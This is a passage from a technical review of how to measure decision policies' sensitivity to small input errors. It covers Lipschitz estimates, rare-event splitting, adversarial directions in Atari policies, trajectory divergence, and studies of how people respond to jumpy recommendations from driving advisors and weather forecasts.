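*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, a robustness score for image classifiers based on this result. For one image, the program draws 1,024 random points nearby, computes the gradient of the difference between the scores of the current class and a rival class at each point, and records the largest gradient. It does this for 500 batches and fits a reverse Weibull curve to the 500 maxima. The curve's upper end is an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant L. If the current class leads its rival by g,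 no perturbation smaller than g / L can close the gap, provided L is correct and the perturbation stays within the sampled region.

The margin and the proof are sound, but L is only an estimate. Weng and colleagues compared the score with the sizes of perturbations that had fooled the classifiers, which a valid lower limit could never exceed. For two of the three large networks, the score exceeded these sizes for at most 4 per cent of images in any test. For the third, Inception-v3, it did so for up to 25 per cent of images, though usually by a small amount.

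Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, found a more basic problem. He put a staircase function, which rounds each input to one of a fixed set of values, in front of a sensitive network. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the edges of the steps, and random points almost never land on an edge. CLEVER therefore measures a gradient of zero and gives the network an excellent score. Replacing each edge with a very narrow ramp satisfies the theory's condition that the function be continuous, but random points still miss the ramps.

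Rule B is a step function with a single jump, so CLEVER would find no sensitivity. Goodfellow adds that numerical rounding can have the same effect. For example, the computed gradient may be exactly zero when a network's output is saturated. The user gets no warning in either case.

In response, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a version in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that replaces a non-differentiable input transformation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This helps when the analyst knows which component obscures the gradient, but a decision tree has no separate component to replace because the policy itself is a step function.

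Finite steps avoid the problem with gradients, but extreme value theory still doesn't suit Rule B. In more than 99 per cent of batches of 100 random states, the largest response is 60, so the maxima vary too little to fit a curve. The theory is more useful for continuous policies whose largest responses vary. CLEVER is still the method that a 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, presents in its section on extreme value theory.

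### Reaching rare flips in stages

*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of common ones. Suppose a policy recommends whichever of two releases scores higher. For each state-perturbation pair, the program computes how far the other release's score is from overtaking the recommended one's.

It draws 10,000 combinations, keeps the 1,000 closest to a flip, and copies them until it has 10,000 again. It then moves each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it further from a flip than the 1,000 survivors were. The steps also follow a rule that keeps the copies distributed as they would be in ordinary operation. The program repeats this until many of the copies flip. If it takes four rounds, and 30 per cent of the final copies flip, the estimated probability is

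0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.00003

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted splitting to neural networks. They tested it on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of these properties could be violated and 328 could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly, while plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed 8 of the rarest violations. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and about 3 minutes with plain sampling.

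The two methods agreed closely where plain sampling could give a reliable answer. Webb and colleagues found that keeping half or a quarter of the samples at each stage, instead of a tenth, introduced bias for the rarer events. Their program would run forever on a network whose output can't flip, so it stops and returns zero once the estimate falls below a chosen limit. A zero therefore means only that the probability is below that limit.

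*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that splitting has been applied to failures of autonomous driving policies, so the method is not limited to classifiers. It needs a score that measures how close a state is to flipping the recommendation. If the analyst can see only Rule B's recommendation, every state looks equally far from a flip until one occurs, so there are no intermediate stages. An analyst who can read the rule could use the distance to the threshold as the score.

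The accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of that score. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared conventional splitting with splitting that uses scores learned from examples of failures and non-failures. For 100 images of handwritten digits, the average probability of a changed classification was 0.40 per cent, estimated from a million random perturbations per image. Conventional splitting gave an average of 0.96 per cent and 70 false positives. Splitting with learned scores gave the correct average to within a relative error of about 1 per cent, and its errors on individual images were 400 to 500 times smaller than those of conventional splitting.

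These events are not especially rare. Plain sampling could estimate a probability of 0.40 per cent to within 10 per cent from about 25,000 perturbations, so the experiment is better evidence that splitting is accurate than that it needs fewer samples. Splitting reduces the number of samples when events are rarer. For a probability of 1 in 100,000, Wang, Dong and colleagues estimate that splitting needs about 100,000 samples and plain sampling about 10 million.

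Splitting and importance sampling can both miss flips that occur in separate regions. A reservoir policy might have one switching point at high storage and another at moderate storage during heavy rain. If all the surviving copies gather around the first, the estimate leaves out the second and is too low, even if repeated runs agree. In a test problem in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), failures occur in three regions, and one becomes easier to overlook as failure becomes rarer. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) lists several separate regions, local optima and rapidly varying scores among the causes of this difficulty.

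More samples per stage reduce the risk. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples can make the result substantially inaccurate. The analyst can also start separate runs in different seasons or regimes and check whether they find the same flips.

### Bracketing the worst case

A search can miss the worst perturbation, so the largest change it finds is only a lower bound on the worst case. *Certification* gives an upper bound by proving that no allowed perturbation can change the action by more than some amount.

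Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is usually impractical. *LiST* (2026), which presents a method for training classifiers with a controlled Lipschitz constant, notes that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

The simplest certificate multiplies the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers. Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, write it out for a policy network:

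K = L_ψ · ∏ (L_σ · M)

The product runs over the hidden layers. For each layer, M is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input, and L_σ is the Lipschitz constant of the function applied next. L_ψ is the Lipschitz constant of the function that produces the final action. Debes and Tuytelaars use the formula to justify assuming that K is finite, which is much easier than finding a useful value for K.

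The product of the layers' constants is often far too large because the layers don't all stretch the same direction. Suppose the first layer multiplies one feature by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Together they leave both features unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer's constant is 10, so the product is 100. With three such pairs of layers, the product is a million, and the true constant is still 1. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) likewise calls global bounds typically too loose to describe a network's behaviour.

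Local bounds cover only the states near the one under test. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes certified local bounds for a conventionally trained network and one trained to be robust, and compares them with how often attacks of the same size succeed. The bounds broadly follow the attack success rates. Designers can also build networks to satisfy a chosen bound from the start.

Even an exact Lipschitz constant can overestimate the response to a finite step. For the steep version of Rule B, with a width of 2 million cubic metres, it gives a limit of 150 cubic metres per second for a step of 20 million cubic metres. But the output stays between 20 and 80 cubic metres per second, so it can change by at most 60. The largest change found by searching is 59, so the true maximum is between 59 and 60. Rule B itself has an infinite Lipschitz constant, so only the range of its output gives a finite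 limit.

The same bracketing works for the share of states at which an allowed perturbation could cause a flip. If a search finds flips at 48 of 1,000 states and a certificate rules them out at 900, the other 52 are unresolved, so the share in that sample is between 4.8 and 10 per cent.

### From data to reported figures

A complete test could run as follows:

1. Fix the version of the policy and any rounding on the operator's screen. Before testing, record the step sizes, the tolerance and the tail summaries.
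2. Collect at least 299 independent episodes if possible. Keep logged states, states from simulations run under the policy, and stress cases in separate sets.
3. Calculate each feature's natural variability from one reference record, and use it for every policy in the comparison.
4. At each state, evaluate the original input, then each feature moved up and down, and then a fixed number of random draws from the measurement errors. Where the worst case matters, add a search.
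5. Measure every change in the action, and store it with the feature and direction that caused it. For each kind of test, take the largest response per state. For random draws, also take a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile.
6. Over each set of states, compute the median, the share above the tolerance, the 99th percentile, the mean of the worst 5 per cent and the maximum.
7. Resample whole episodes to obtain a range for each figure except the maximum. If no episode contains a flip, divide 3 by the number of episodes to get an upper limit on the share that do.
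8. If flips are too rare to count, use importance sampling or splitting. First check the method against plain sampling on a more common event, such as a smaller change in action, and then repeat it from several starting points.
9. Inspect the states with the largest responses. Remove impossible inputs, record how many there were, and repeat steps 6 and 7 without them.
10. Report the figures with the number of states and episodes, the step sizes and the source of the states. Label the result of a search as a lower limit on the worst case and a certificate as an upper limit.

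## What happens when trained policies are perturbed?

Ahn and colleagues directly measured the input sensitivity of policies for five simulated tasks, including controlling a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". They trained the policies with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic), and several smoothing methods, with ten training runs for each combination.

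At every observation a policy visited, they drew ten random errors and compared the actions with and without each error. The error in each feature was uniform between −σ and σ times that feature's standard deviation. The standard deviations came from the unsmoothed policy's record, so every smoothing method faced errors on the same scale. The summary statistic was half the mean squared change in the action:

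score = ½ · mean of |π(s + δ) − π(s)|²

Ahn and colleagues plot this score for all the methods, but they print exact values for only two versions of PPO. Both versions penalise changes in the action from one step to the next. One keeps the penalty constant during training, and the other raises it gradually from zero. The scores for the hopper are in units of 0.0001:

| Error size σ | Constant penalty | Rising penalty |
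|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| 0.10 | 5.15 | 4.16 |
| 0.20 | 20.41 | 16.47 |
| 0.30 | 45.17 | 36.49 |

The root-mean-square change in the action is the square root of twice the score. At σ = 0.30, it was 0.095 with the constant penalty and 0.085 with the rising one, for motors that accept commands from −1 to 1. The ant's actions changed by about 0.02 at the same σ, and the walker's changed by about 0.14 at a smaller σ of 0.25.

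On the hopper, the rising penalty and a method that limits the network's Lipschitz constant led to comparable sensitivity. With PPO, however, the mean return was 3,002 under the rising penalty and only 1,878 under the Lipschitz limit.

### What the mean square can and cannot reveal

Squaring gives large changes extra weight, but the score, like the plain mean, can be the same for rare large changes as for frequent moderate ones. In the reservoir test with a step of 20 million cubic metres, Rule A scores 0.5 and Rule B scores about 87. A rule whose release changed by 13 cubic metres per second at every state would also score about 87.

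If the action changes in proportion to the error, as with Rule A, a sixfold larger error multiplies the score by 36. With a jump like Rule B's, larger errors make jumps more frequent but no larger, so the score grows only about sixfold. Both hopper scores grow by a factor of 35 when σ rises sixfold, from 0.05 to 0.30, so gradual responses probably account for almost all of the average.

That inference applies only to two smoothed policies, in which jumps are least likely. Even these policies could have a very small number of jumps that don't visibly affect the growth.

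In another test, Ahn and colleagues collected 10,000 episodes from each policy, picked out groups of moments that led to nearly the same next state, and compared the actions within each group. For unsmoothed PPO on the hopper, the mean squared difference between actions was 0.421 in groups of 128 and 0.384 in groups of 4. For the version with the rising penalty, it was 0.012 in groups of 128 and 0.006 in groups of 4.

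Smaller groups contain more similar outcomes, so if a policy changes gradually, its actions should also be more similar within them. The unsmoothed policy's actions hardly became more similar, which would fit a policy that changes abruptly. But a gradual policy could also produce this result, because two different poses can lead to the same next pose only when the motors push differently. Perturbing one pose at a time would distinguish the two explanations.

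Noise also reduced unsmoothed PPO's mean return on the hopper, from 2,658 without noise to 1,343 at σ = 0.50. In a separate task, a robot arm had to stay within 5 centimetres of a target for one second. The unsmoothed policy succeeded 88.5 per cent of the time in simulation but at only one of 36 targets on the real arm, where it oscillated more. A real arm differs from its simulator in many ways, so the drop cannot be attributed to sensor errors alone.

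### Successful runs that changed

Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, examined policies that turn camera images, a written instruction and a robot arm's joint positions into motor commands. They used four suites of ten simulated tabletop tasks. The seven perturbations were sensor noise and changes to the camera angle, the robot's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the object layout and the wording of the instruction. Many of these were far larger than a slight error in one feature. Moving the camera, for example, alters most of the image.

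They kept only the runs in which the robot completed its task. For each run, they measured its duration, the total opening and closing of the gripper, the length of the arm's path, and the arm's jerk, which is the rate at which its acceleration changes. They averaged each measure over a task's runs, calculated the percentage change from the unperturbed average, and took the median of these changes over the ten tasks.

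Two of the policies, π0.5 and VLANeXt, had almost the same success rate when the camera moved in the suite that tests spatial arrangement:

| Measure | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Change in duration | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Change in gripper movement | +37.8% | +2.5% |
| Change in mean jerk | +24.1% | +3.2% |
| Change in 95th percentile of jerk | +48.7% | +12.8% |

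A success rate does not distinguish between these runs. In one, π0.5 dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate, which counted as a success.

Across 63 combinations of policy, suite and perturbation, larger drops in success rate tended to accompany larger changes in behaviour. The rank correlation was 0.54 for the 95th percentile of jerk and 0.43 for mean jerk, so the success rate reflects only part of the change in behaviour.

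This study reports both the mean and the 95th percentile of jerk over each run, which is close to comparing a typical figure with a tail figure. The policies can rank in opposite orders on the two measures. When the robot's starting pose changed in the suite with varied goals, mean jerk rose more for VLANeXt (5.9 per cent) than for π0.5 (2.8 per cent), but the 95th percentile rose more for π0.5 (15.8 per cent) than for VLANeXt (9.8 per cent).

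The order of the two policies reverses in 8 of the 28 combinations of suite and perturbation tested on both. In seven of those, the changes are too small to mean much, with a statistically significant increase on at most two of the ten tasks. Only the reversal under a changed starting pose has larger effects, and Higham and colleagues did not test whether the difference between the two policies was significant.

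Jerk is also different from input sensitivity. An arm that starts in a different pose has to follow a different path, so even a policy whose actions change gradually with the observed state could produce more jerk.

Keeping only successful runs can make a perturbed policy look steadier than it is. When the lighting was changed in the goal suite, gripper movement varied less between successful runs than under the original lighting. The median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that extreme values barely affect, fell by 28 per cent for π0.5 and 21 per cent for VLANeXt. Higham and colleagues suggest the policies may have become worse at recovering from a bad grasp. Runs that needed a second attempt would then fail and be excluded from the data.

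The problem is greatest when few runs succeed. A third policy, OpenVLA-OFT, completed only 148 of 700 runs from a changed starting pose, so its behaviour figures cover about a fifth of those runs.

A median over tasks can also hide large changes on individual tasks. If a perturbation tripled the jerk on four of ten tasks and left the other six unchanged, the median change would be zero. Higham and colleagues partly avoid this by also reporting how many tasks had a significant increase, but that number doesn't show how large the worst increase was.

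An average success rate can hide large changes on individual tasks. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) reports a robot policy's success rates on five tasks with noisy sensor input. The rates ranged from 3 to 53 per cent, with a mean of 26.6 per cent. Adding a correction to the network's internal signals at one particular strength raised the mean only to 32.6 per cent, but success rose from 10 to 80 per cent on one task and fell from 53 to 17 per cent on another.

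### Directions that mislead Atari policies

The earlier attacks by Huang and colleagues calculated a new change to the pixels for every screen. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, asked whether one fixed change would work on many screens. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of a task, and here each game is one.)

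Korkmaz took one state from one episode and searched for the smallest change to its pixels that would alter the policy's choice of action. This change gives a *direction*, which is how much to brighten or darken each pixel relative to the others. Korkmaz then added a change in that direction, at a fixed size, to every state of a different episode. The size was small enough that random noise of the same total magnitude had little effect.

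The measure, called impact, was the loss of score as a share of the largest possible loss. An impact of 0 means the normal score, and 1 means the score from always choosing the worst action. Each figure is a mean over ten episodes:

| Game | Random noise | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
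| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

If tested with random noise alone, these policies would have seemed robust. The result for directions from other games is less certain because it depends on the search method. With a second method, directions from other games worked well in RoadRunner and Pong but had an impact of 0.04 or less in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot.

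Impact measures lost score, so it can differ from the size or frequency of changes in action. In JamesBond, perturbing each screen in a newly calculated direction had an impact of 0.10, compared with 0.61 for one fixed direction. The fixed direction kept pushing the policy towards the same action, which stopped the player from jumping far enough over obstacles, while the new directions pushed it towards different actions on different screens. Consistent errors can therefore lower the score more than errors chosen separately for each screen to change the recommended action.

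Korkmaz also tested policies that had undergone *adversarial training*, which includes perturbations designed to mislead the network. Directions calculated from ordinary policies still had an impact of 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong, while random noise of the same size had an impact of at most 0.06. So the adversarially trained policies shared some of the ordinary policies' weaknesses.

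Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more complicated picture. This study calculated, at each state, the gradient gᵢ that shows which small change to the pixels most quickly weakens the policy's preference for its current action. The main sensitive direction z, with length 1, is the one that maximises

mean of (z · gᵢ)²

The main directions of adversarially trained policies were concentrated in different parts of the screen from those of ordinary policies, so the two kinds of policy are not sensitive in exactly the same way. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a policy can be most sensitive in one direction and still be sensitive enough in another for a perturbation taken from another policy to ruin its score.

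The formula also squares each gradient before averaging, so a state whose gradient is 100 times the usual size counts as much as 10,000 ordinary states. A few extreme states can therefore determine the main direction. This direction can also differ between two runs of the same policy. One score measures how much sensitivity one run's direction captures in the other, where 1 is the most any direction could capture. The average was 0.99 for the game Freeway but 0.49 for Pong.

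The 2024 study also recorded the size of the gradient at each state in three games. In two of them, RoadRunner and Freeway, the adversarially trained policy's gradient varied much more from state to state, with sudden jumps, while the ordinary policy's stayed closer to its mean. Training meant to make a policy robust may therefore have given its gradient distribution a heavier tail. The evidence is limited because the gradients are standardised, so the graph shows the shape of each distribution but not which policy has the higher median. A large gradient also doesn't guarantee that a small finite step will change the recommended action.

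Perturbations can reduce a policy's performance even when they are chosen without knowledge of the policy. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) compared optimised attacks on Atari policies with changes chosen without access to the network. These changes reduced performance more than the optimised attacks did, even though the altered screens looked more like the originals. Korkmaz's 2024 study lists such changes, including slight rotation, blurring, and shifts in brightness and contrast.

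### One action or a whole trajectory?

Input sensitivity is a comparison of two actions at a single moment. When the policy runs, each action affects the next state, which affects the next action, so a small difference can fade or grow over time.

*Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* includes both kinds of test. The 1,512 extra calls described earlier measured only the immediate change in action. In 21 further episodes, the experimenters set the network's memory to zero before every call and let the robot act on the network's output, so the effects could build up.

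Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied how the effects of small changes in state build up over time. In one example, they turned a simulated walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start, then let a trained policy control it without further interference. After about 50 steps, its movement differed greatly from the undisturbed walk, and so did the total reward.

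They measured the rate of separation by the maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ.

 The Lyapunov exponent is a different quantity from the Lipschitz constant, despite the similar name. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance d₀ apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

dₜ ≈ d₀ · exp(λt)

The copies converge if λ is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive. In a *chaotic* system, they separate but stay within a limited region, so the walker may keep walking while its exact pose becomes unpredictable.

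Young and Pugeault trained three copies of each policy on seven simulated tasks, using the algorithms SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. They displaced each of 20 initial states by 0.0001 in every dimension, whether that dimension was a position, an angle or a speed. The policies trained with SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on the three simplest tasks. All three algorithms led to chaotic motion on the walking, standing and running tasks.

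Dreamer V3's results show how little the reward reveals about this. The maximum reward is 1,000:

| Task | Mean reward | λ per step | Steps for a tenfold separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 979 | 0.025 | 92 |
| Run (a "cheetah" with two legs) | 738 | 0.034 | 68 |
| Stand (walker) | 973 | 0.169 | 14 |
| Walk (walker) | 949 | 0.161 | 14 |

For the walking task, the separation grows by only about 17 per cent per step. At that rate, it takes 57 steps to grow from 0.0001 to 1, so a trajectory can diverge without a single large jump in the action.

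The growth in one step depends on both the policy and the system it controls. If f gives the next state from the current state and action, a small separation d changes approximately as

dₜ₊₁ ≈ (∂f/∂s + ∂f/∂a · J) · dₜ

where J is the policy's Jacobian. Suppose a system's next state is 1.2 times its current state plus the action. A policy that always returns 0 has no input sensitivity, but a separation grows by 20 per cent per step and is about 9,100 times larger after 50 steps. A policy that returns −0.9 times the state is more sensitive, yet it shrinks the separation to 0.3 of its size at every step.

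Under Rule B, a small difference in storage can change the release a lot without making storage diverge much. As in the earlier example, a steady inflow keeps storage within about 3 million cubic metres of the threshold. Two identical reservoirs that start 1 million cubic metres apart can have releases that differ by 60 on the same day, but once both are near the threshold, their storage never differs by more than about 5 million cubic metres.

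Young and Pugeault displaced the simulated body, whereas a sensor error leaves the body where it is. Their results are still relevant to sensor errors, because a wrong reading that changes one action will displace the body slightly, and that displacement can then grow. They also found that the exponent was zero when no policy acted, and concluded that the controllers influence stability. However, a collapsed walker is doing a different task from a walking one, so part of the difference may come from the difficulty of walking. Each combination had only three trained copies, so independent replication would make the exponents more reliable.

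### Medians and tails for the same policy

None of these experiments reports both the median and an upper quantile of the change in action for the same policies. A limited search of preprints, including work on reservoir control and comparisons of trees with networks, found no study that does. The search did not cover medicine, energy or traffic, so such a study may exist in those fields.

The published averages allow a wide range of values for the median and 99th percentile of the change in action. For the hopper at σ = 0.30 with the constant penalty, the mean squared change is 0.0090. At least half of the changes are at least as large as the median, so a median above 0.13 would push the mean square above 0.0090. By the same reasoning, the 99th percentile can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95.

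With the rising penalty, the median can be at most 0.12 and the 99th percentile at most 0.85. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the policy with the lower average could have the higher median, the higher 99th percentile, or both. Averaging over ten training runs adds to the uncertainty, because one run could have produced a policy with frequent jumps while the other nine produced policies with none.

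Ahn and colleagues' procedure already generates the changes needed to calculate both figures. Testing a decision tree fitted to imitate the network with the same ten errors per observation would also allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of policy on the same states.

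## Does the upper tail matter more when people carry out the policy?

In most of the experiments so far, the policy controlled a robot or a game directly. The invented reservoir works differently, because an operator reads the recommended release and decides whether to open the gates. That gives a reason to think rare large jumps are worse than their frequency suggests:

1. People who carry out recommendations learn to predict them from a simple mental model, such as "slightly more water, slightly more release".
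2. A rare jump that they can't explain damages this model more than frequent small changes do.
3. After such a jump they override good recommendations, delay them, or stop judging them and follow every one.
4. A rare jump therefore costs more than the loss on the day it happens.

The conclusion also requires that people make worse decisions when they depart from the policy, which isn't always true.

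### When does a jump surprise someone?

Let m(s) be the release that the operator expects in state s. The operator's surprise is then

U(s) = |π(s) − m(s)|

High tail sensitivity and frequent surprises are different problems. Rule B's jump never surprises an operator who knows where the threshold is, provided that the operator and the rule use the same gauge reading. A policy that combines 33 features may have no jumps and still be impossible for a person to predict.

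They are connected when the operator expects gradual changes. The input sensitivity S(s) can't exceed the surprise before and after the perturbation plus the change in what the operator expects:

S(s) ≤ U(s) + U(s + δ) + |m(s + δ) − m(s)|

If the operator expects a small rise in storage to increase the recommendation by 1 cubic metre per second, Rule B's jump of 60 is 59 more than expected. The operator's expectation must therefore be wrong by at least 29.5 cubic metres per second on at least one side of the threshold.

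The operator sees one recommendation a day and never learns what the policy would have recommended for a slightly different reading. If storage rises overnight from 1,198 to 1,201 million cubic metres, a quarter of a typical day's change, the release jumps from 20 to 80. That looks strange, though the same jump would look sensible after a very wet week. The studies of people described below all measured changes over time, not input sensitivity.

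### Drivers who received speed advice

The most direct evidence comes from *Lessons in Cooperation* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), a driving-simulator study in which 16 volunteers each drove one of 40 cars on a single-lane ring road about 640 metres long. Traffic on such a ring forms waves in which cars repeatedly stop and start. After 90 seconds, and for the next 200, a learned policy recommended speeds meant to smooth out these waves. The speedometer showed the recommended speed as a red line inside a green band extending 1 metre per second either way.

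Each volunteer tried nine policies in random order: three types, each in versions that held a recommendation for at least 5, 7 or 10 seconds. The first type, a *piecewise constant* policy, learned to maximise the driver's own speed. The two *residual* types added a learned correction to the first type's recommendation, and one of them also adapted to the driver's habits. After every drive the volunteers rated their workload and the system's usability, then gave an interview.

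Drivers disliked large or sudden changes in the advised speed and preferred gradual ones. Some policies alternated between advising roughly 15 and 60 miles per hour, which one driver called pointless because either speed caused trouble with the surrounding traffic. But drivers also complained about advice that stayed constant for long periods, because it seemed unresponsive and sometimes failed to slow them down as they approached the car ahead.

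*Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) adds measurements that appear to come from the same 16 drivers, since the two papers quote identical remarks. Drivers particularly disliked jumps of more than 10 miles per hour and tolerated smaller ones. The piecewise constant policies made jumps of more than 50 miles per hour, while the residual policies' jumps stayed below 20.

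These complaints support the idea that large jumps are hard to follow, but the reason may be physical rather than a matter of what drivers expect. Speeding up from 15 to 60 miles per hour adds about 20 metres per second. At a comfortable acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that takes 10 seconds, the longest time any of the policies held its advice. A change of 10 miles per hour takes just over 2 seconds. A computer driving the same car would have the same difficulty.

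The drivers' ratings depended strongly on how long each recommendation lasted:

| Time each speed was held | Recommendations in 200 seconds | Workload | Usability (out of 100) | Willingness to use it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 40 | 10.39 | 46.97 | 1.85 |
| 7 seconds | about 29 | 8.81 | 59.43 | 2.23 |
| 10 seconds | 20 | 6.49 | 69.89 | 2.81 |

The study's clearest numerical result concerns how often the advice could change, rather than how far it jumped. It supports the objection that frequent changes tire people, but it doesn't show that frequent *small* changes do, because the policies with short holds also made large jumps.

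The effect of policy type on workload is less clear. Hasan and colleagues report no significant difference (F = 4.179, p > 0.1), where F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. But with the 2 and 144 degrees of freedom they report, that F corresponds to a p of about 0.02, so either the F or the p must be wrong.

If the F value is right, the difference goes against the argument. Averaged over the three holding times, workload was 7.9 for the piecewise constant policies, which made the largest jumps, and 8.8 and 9.0 for the two residual types. One explanation is that the piecewise constant policies sometimes recommended one slow speed for the whole drive, which was easy to follow. The average combines those drives with the ones that had jumps, so it is weak evidence of how the jumps affected workload.

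### Did jumpy advice lose more of its benefit?

If people carry out jumpy advice badly, its benefit should shrink more when real drivers replace simulated ones. Hasan and colleagues tested the same policies on both, so their mean speeds allow a rough check. The simulated drivers also followed the advice imperfectly, for example by driving a fixed amount below the recommended speed. The fall in mean speed from simulated to real drivers was:

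| Policy | 5-second hold | 7-second hold | 10-second hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant | 13% | 20% | 22% |
| Residual | 7% | 11% | 11% |
| Residual, adapted to the driver | 15% | 11% | 10% |

The piecewise constant policies lost about twice as much speed as the residual ones at the two longer holds, as expected from the argument. At the shortest hold, the results were mixed.

Jumps may not be the cause, though. The residual policies trained with simulated drivers who departed from the advice, while the piecewise constant policies trained assuming drivers would follow it exactly. So the residual policies would have been better prepared for real people even if both kinds of policy had made equally large jumps in their advice.

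The experimenters also repeated any drive that ended in a collision. The 16 drivers had 14 collisions, so the published speeds leave out some of the worst drives. If jumps made collisions more likely, the comparison would understate the harm from jumps.

### What did the drivers expect?

The interviews provide some evidence that people rely on simple mental models. One driver checked the gap ahead before following advice to speed up and otherwise obeyed only advice to slow down. Another ignored every recommendation above 20 miles per hour. Drivers also expected the nine policies to behave alike, but the policies behaved differently.

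A third driver had noticed that high recommendations tended to precede low ones and disregarded some of the advice in anticipation. This driver had come to expect large jumps, which fits the idea that rare jumps are more surprising than frequent ones, but this is one person's account of one strategy. Hasan and colleagues could have measured drivers' mental models directly by asking them to predict the next recommendation and checking their predictions, but they did not.

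Eight of the 16 said they would ignore the advice to some extent because they had lost trust in it. If a system was mostly reasonable and only occasionally recommended an absurd speed, drivers wanted to reject only the absurd recommendations. They wanted to abandon a system completely if it was erratic throughout.

Some drivers said they obeyed bad advice only because the experiment required it, which is different from following it blindly after losing the ability to judge it. The interviews contain no clear case of such blind following.

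The volunteers averaged 24 years old, and a single researcher sorted their interview answers into themes. Neither paper tests input sensitivity. An experimenter could measure it at recorded moments of driving, then ask drivers to rate moments with large and small responses without telling them which were which.

### Forecasts that change from one day to the next

Weather forecasters worry about a similar problem. If they predict on Monday that Wednesday will bring 4 inches of snow, then predict 7 on Tuesday, the second forecast may be more accurate, but people may trust it less because it contradicts the first.

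In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) tested this with students who had to advise schools on whether to close. The students saw one forecast two days before the snow and a second the day before. They then recommended closing if they expected 6 inches or more. After learning how much snow fell, they rated their trust in the forecasts on a scale from 1 to 6.

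Some pairs of forecasts were consistent, while others changed by an inch or two between the first day and the second. The second forecast was either exactly right or wrong by 2 inches. Inaccuracy is the main alternative explanation for any loss of trust, because people often learn that a recommender was wrong at the same time as they see its recommendation change.

| Experiment | Participants | Share of changes that crossed 6 inches | Trust lost through inconsistency | Trust lost through inaccuracy |
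|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | half | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 162 | half | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 158 | all | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Inconsistency reduced trust in all three experiments, but inaccuracy reduced it more. The loss from inconsistency was greatest in the third experiment, where every change moved the forecast across the threshold for closing schools. This fits the idea that a change that reverses a decision reduces trust more than an equal change that doesn't. But the experiments used different students and partly different snowfall values, so comparing them provides only weak evidence for this.

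Inconsistent forecasts also affected what people did. In the second experiment, students were told to close only if they expected at least 6 inches. When the latest forecast was 4 inches, they advised closing 9 per cent of the time if the earlier forecast had been the same, and 23 per cent if it had been different. The changed forecast apparently made them less sure, so they chose the cautious option more often. This is the best evidence here that an unstable recommendation changes later actions, although the students were given a forecast rather than a recommended action and still had to decide what to do.

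The first experiment also gave evidence against a lasting effect. Each fictitious forecasting company was either always consistent or always inconsistent, so that distrust could build up over six forecasts, but it did so in only one of eight blocks. Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that the trust people lost after one inconsistent forecast mostly did not carry over to the next.

Burgeno and Joslyn then repeated the task with more realistic data in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust* (2023). They used forecasts from a real snowstorm in the eastern United States, with a few alterations. The forecast changed by up to 8 inches, and 398 students made 130 decisions each.

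Trust rose slightly with larger changes, although Burgeno and Joslyn had predicted that it would fall. Each additional inch of change multiplied the odds of a lower trust rating by 0.93, while each additional inch of error multiplied those odds by 1.15. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that the changes may have alerted people to uncertainty and made them more careful.

This finding may not carry over to control policies, where it would make large jumps useful warnings. People can explain a changed forecast because they know that forecasts improve as the day approaches. In the first of the 2020 experiments, a 1-inch rise in the second forecast raised students' own estimates by 0.83 inches, compared with only 0.11 inches for the same rise in the first forecast. An operator whose recommended release quadruples while the lake looks the same has no such explanation. The forecasting experiments therefore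 test whether changes in general reduce trust, but not how unexplained changes affect it.

### Absurd recommendations and plausible ones

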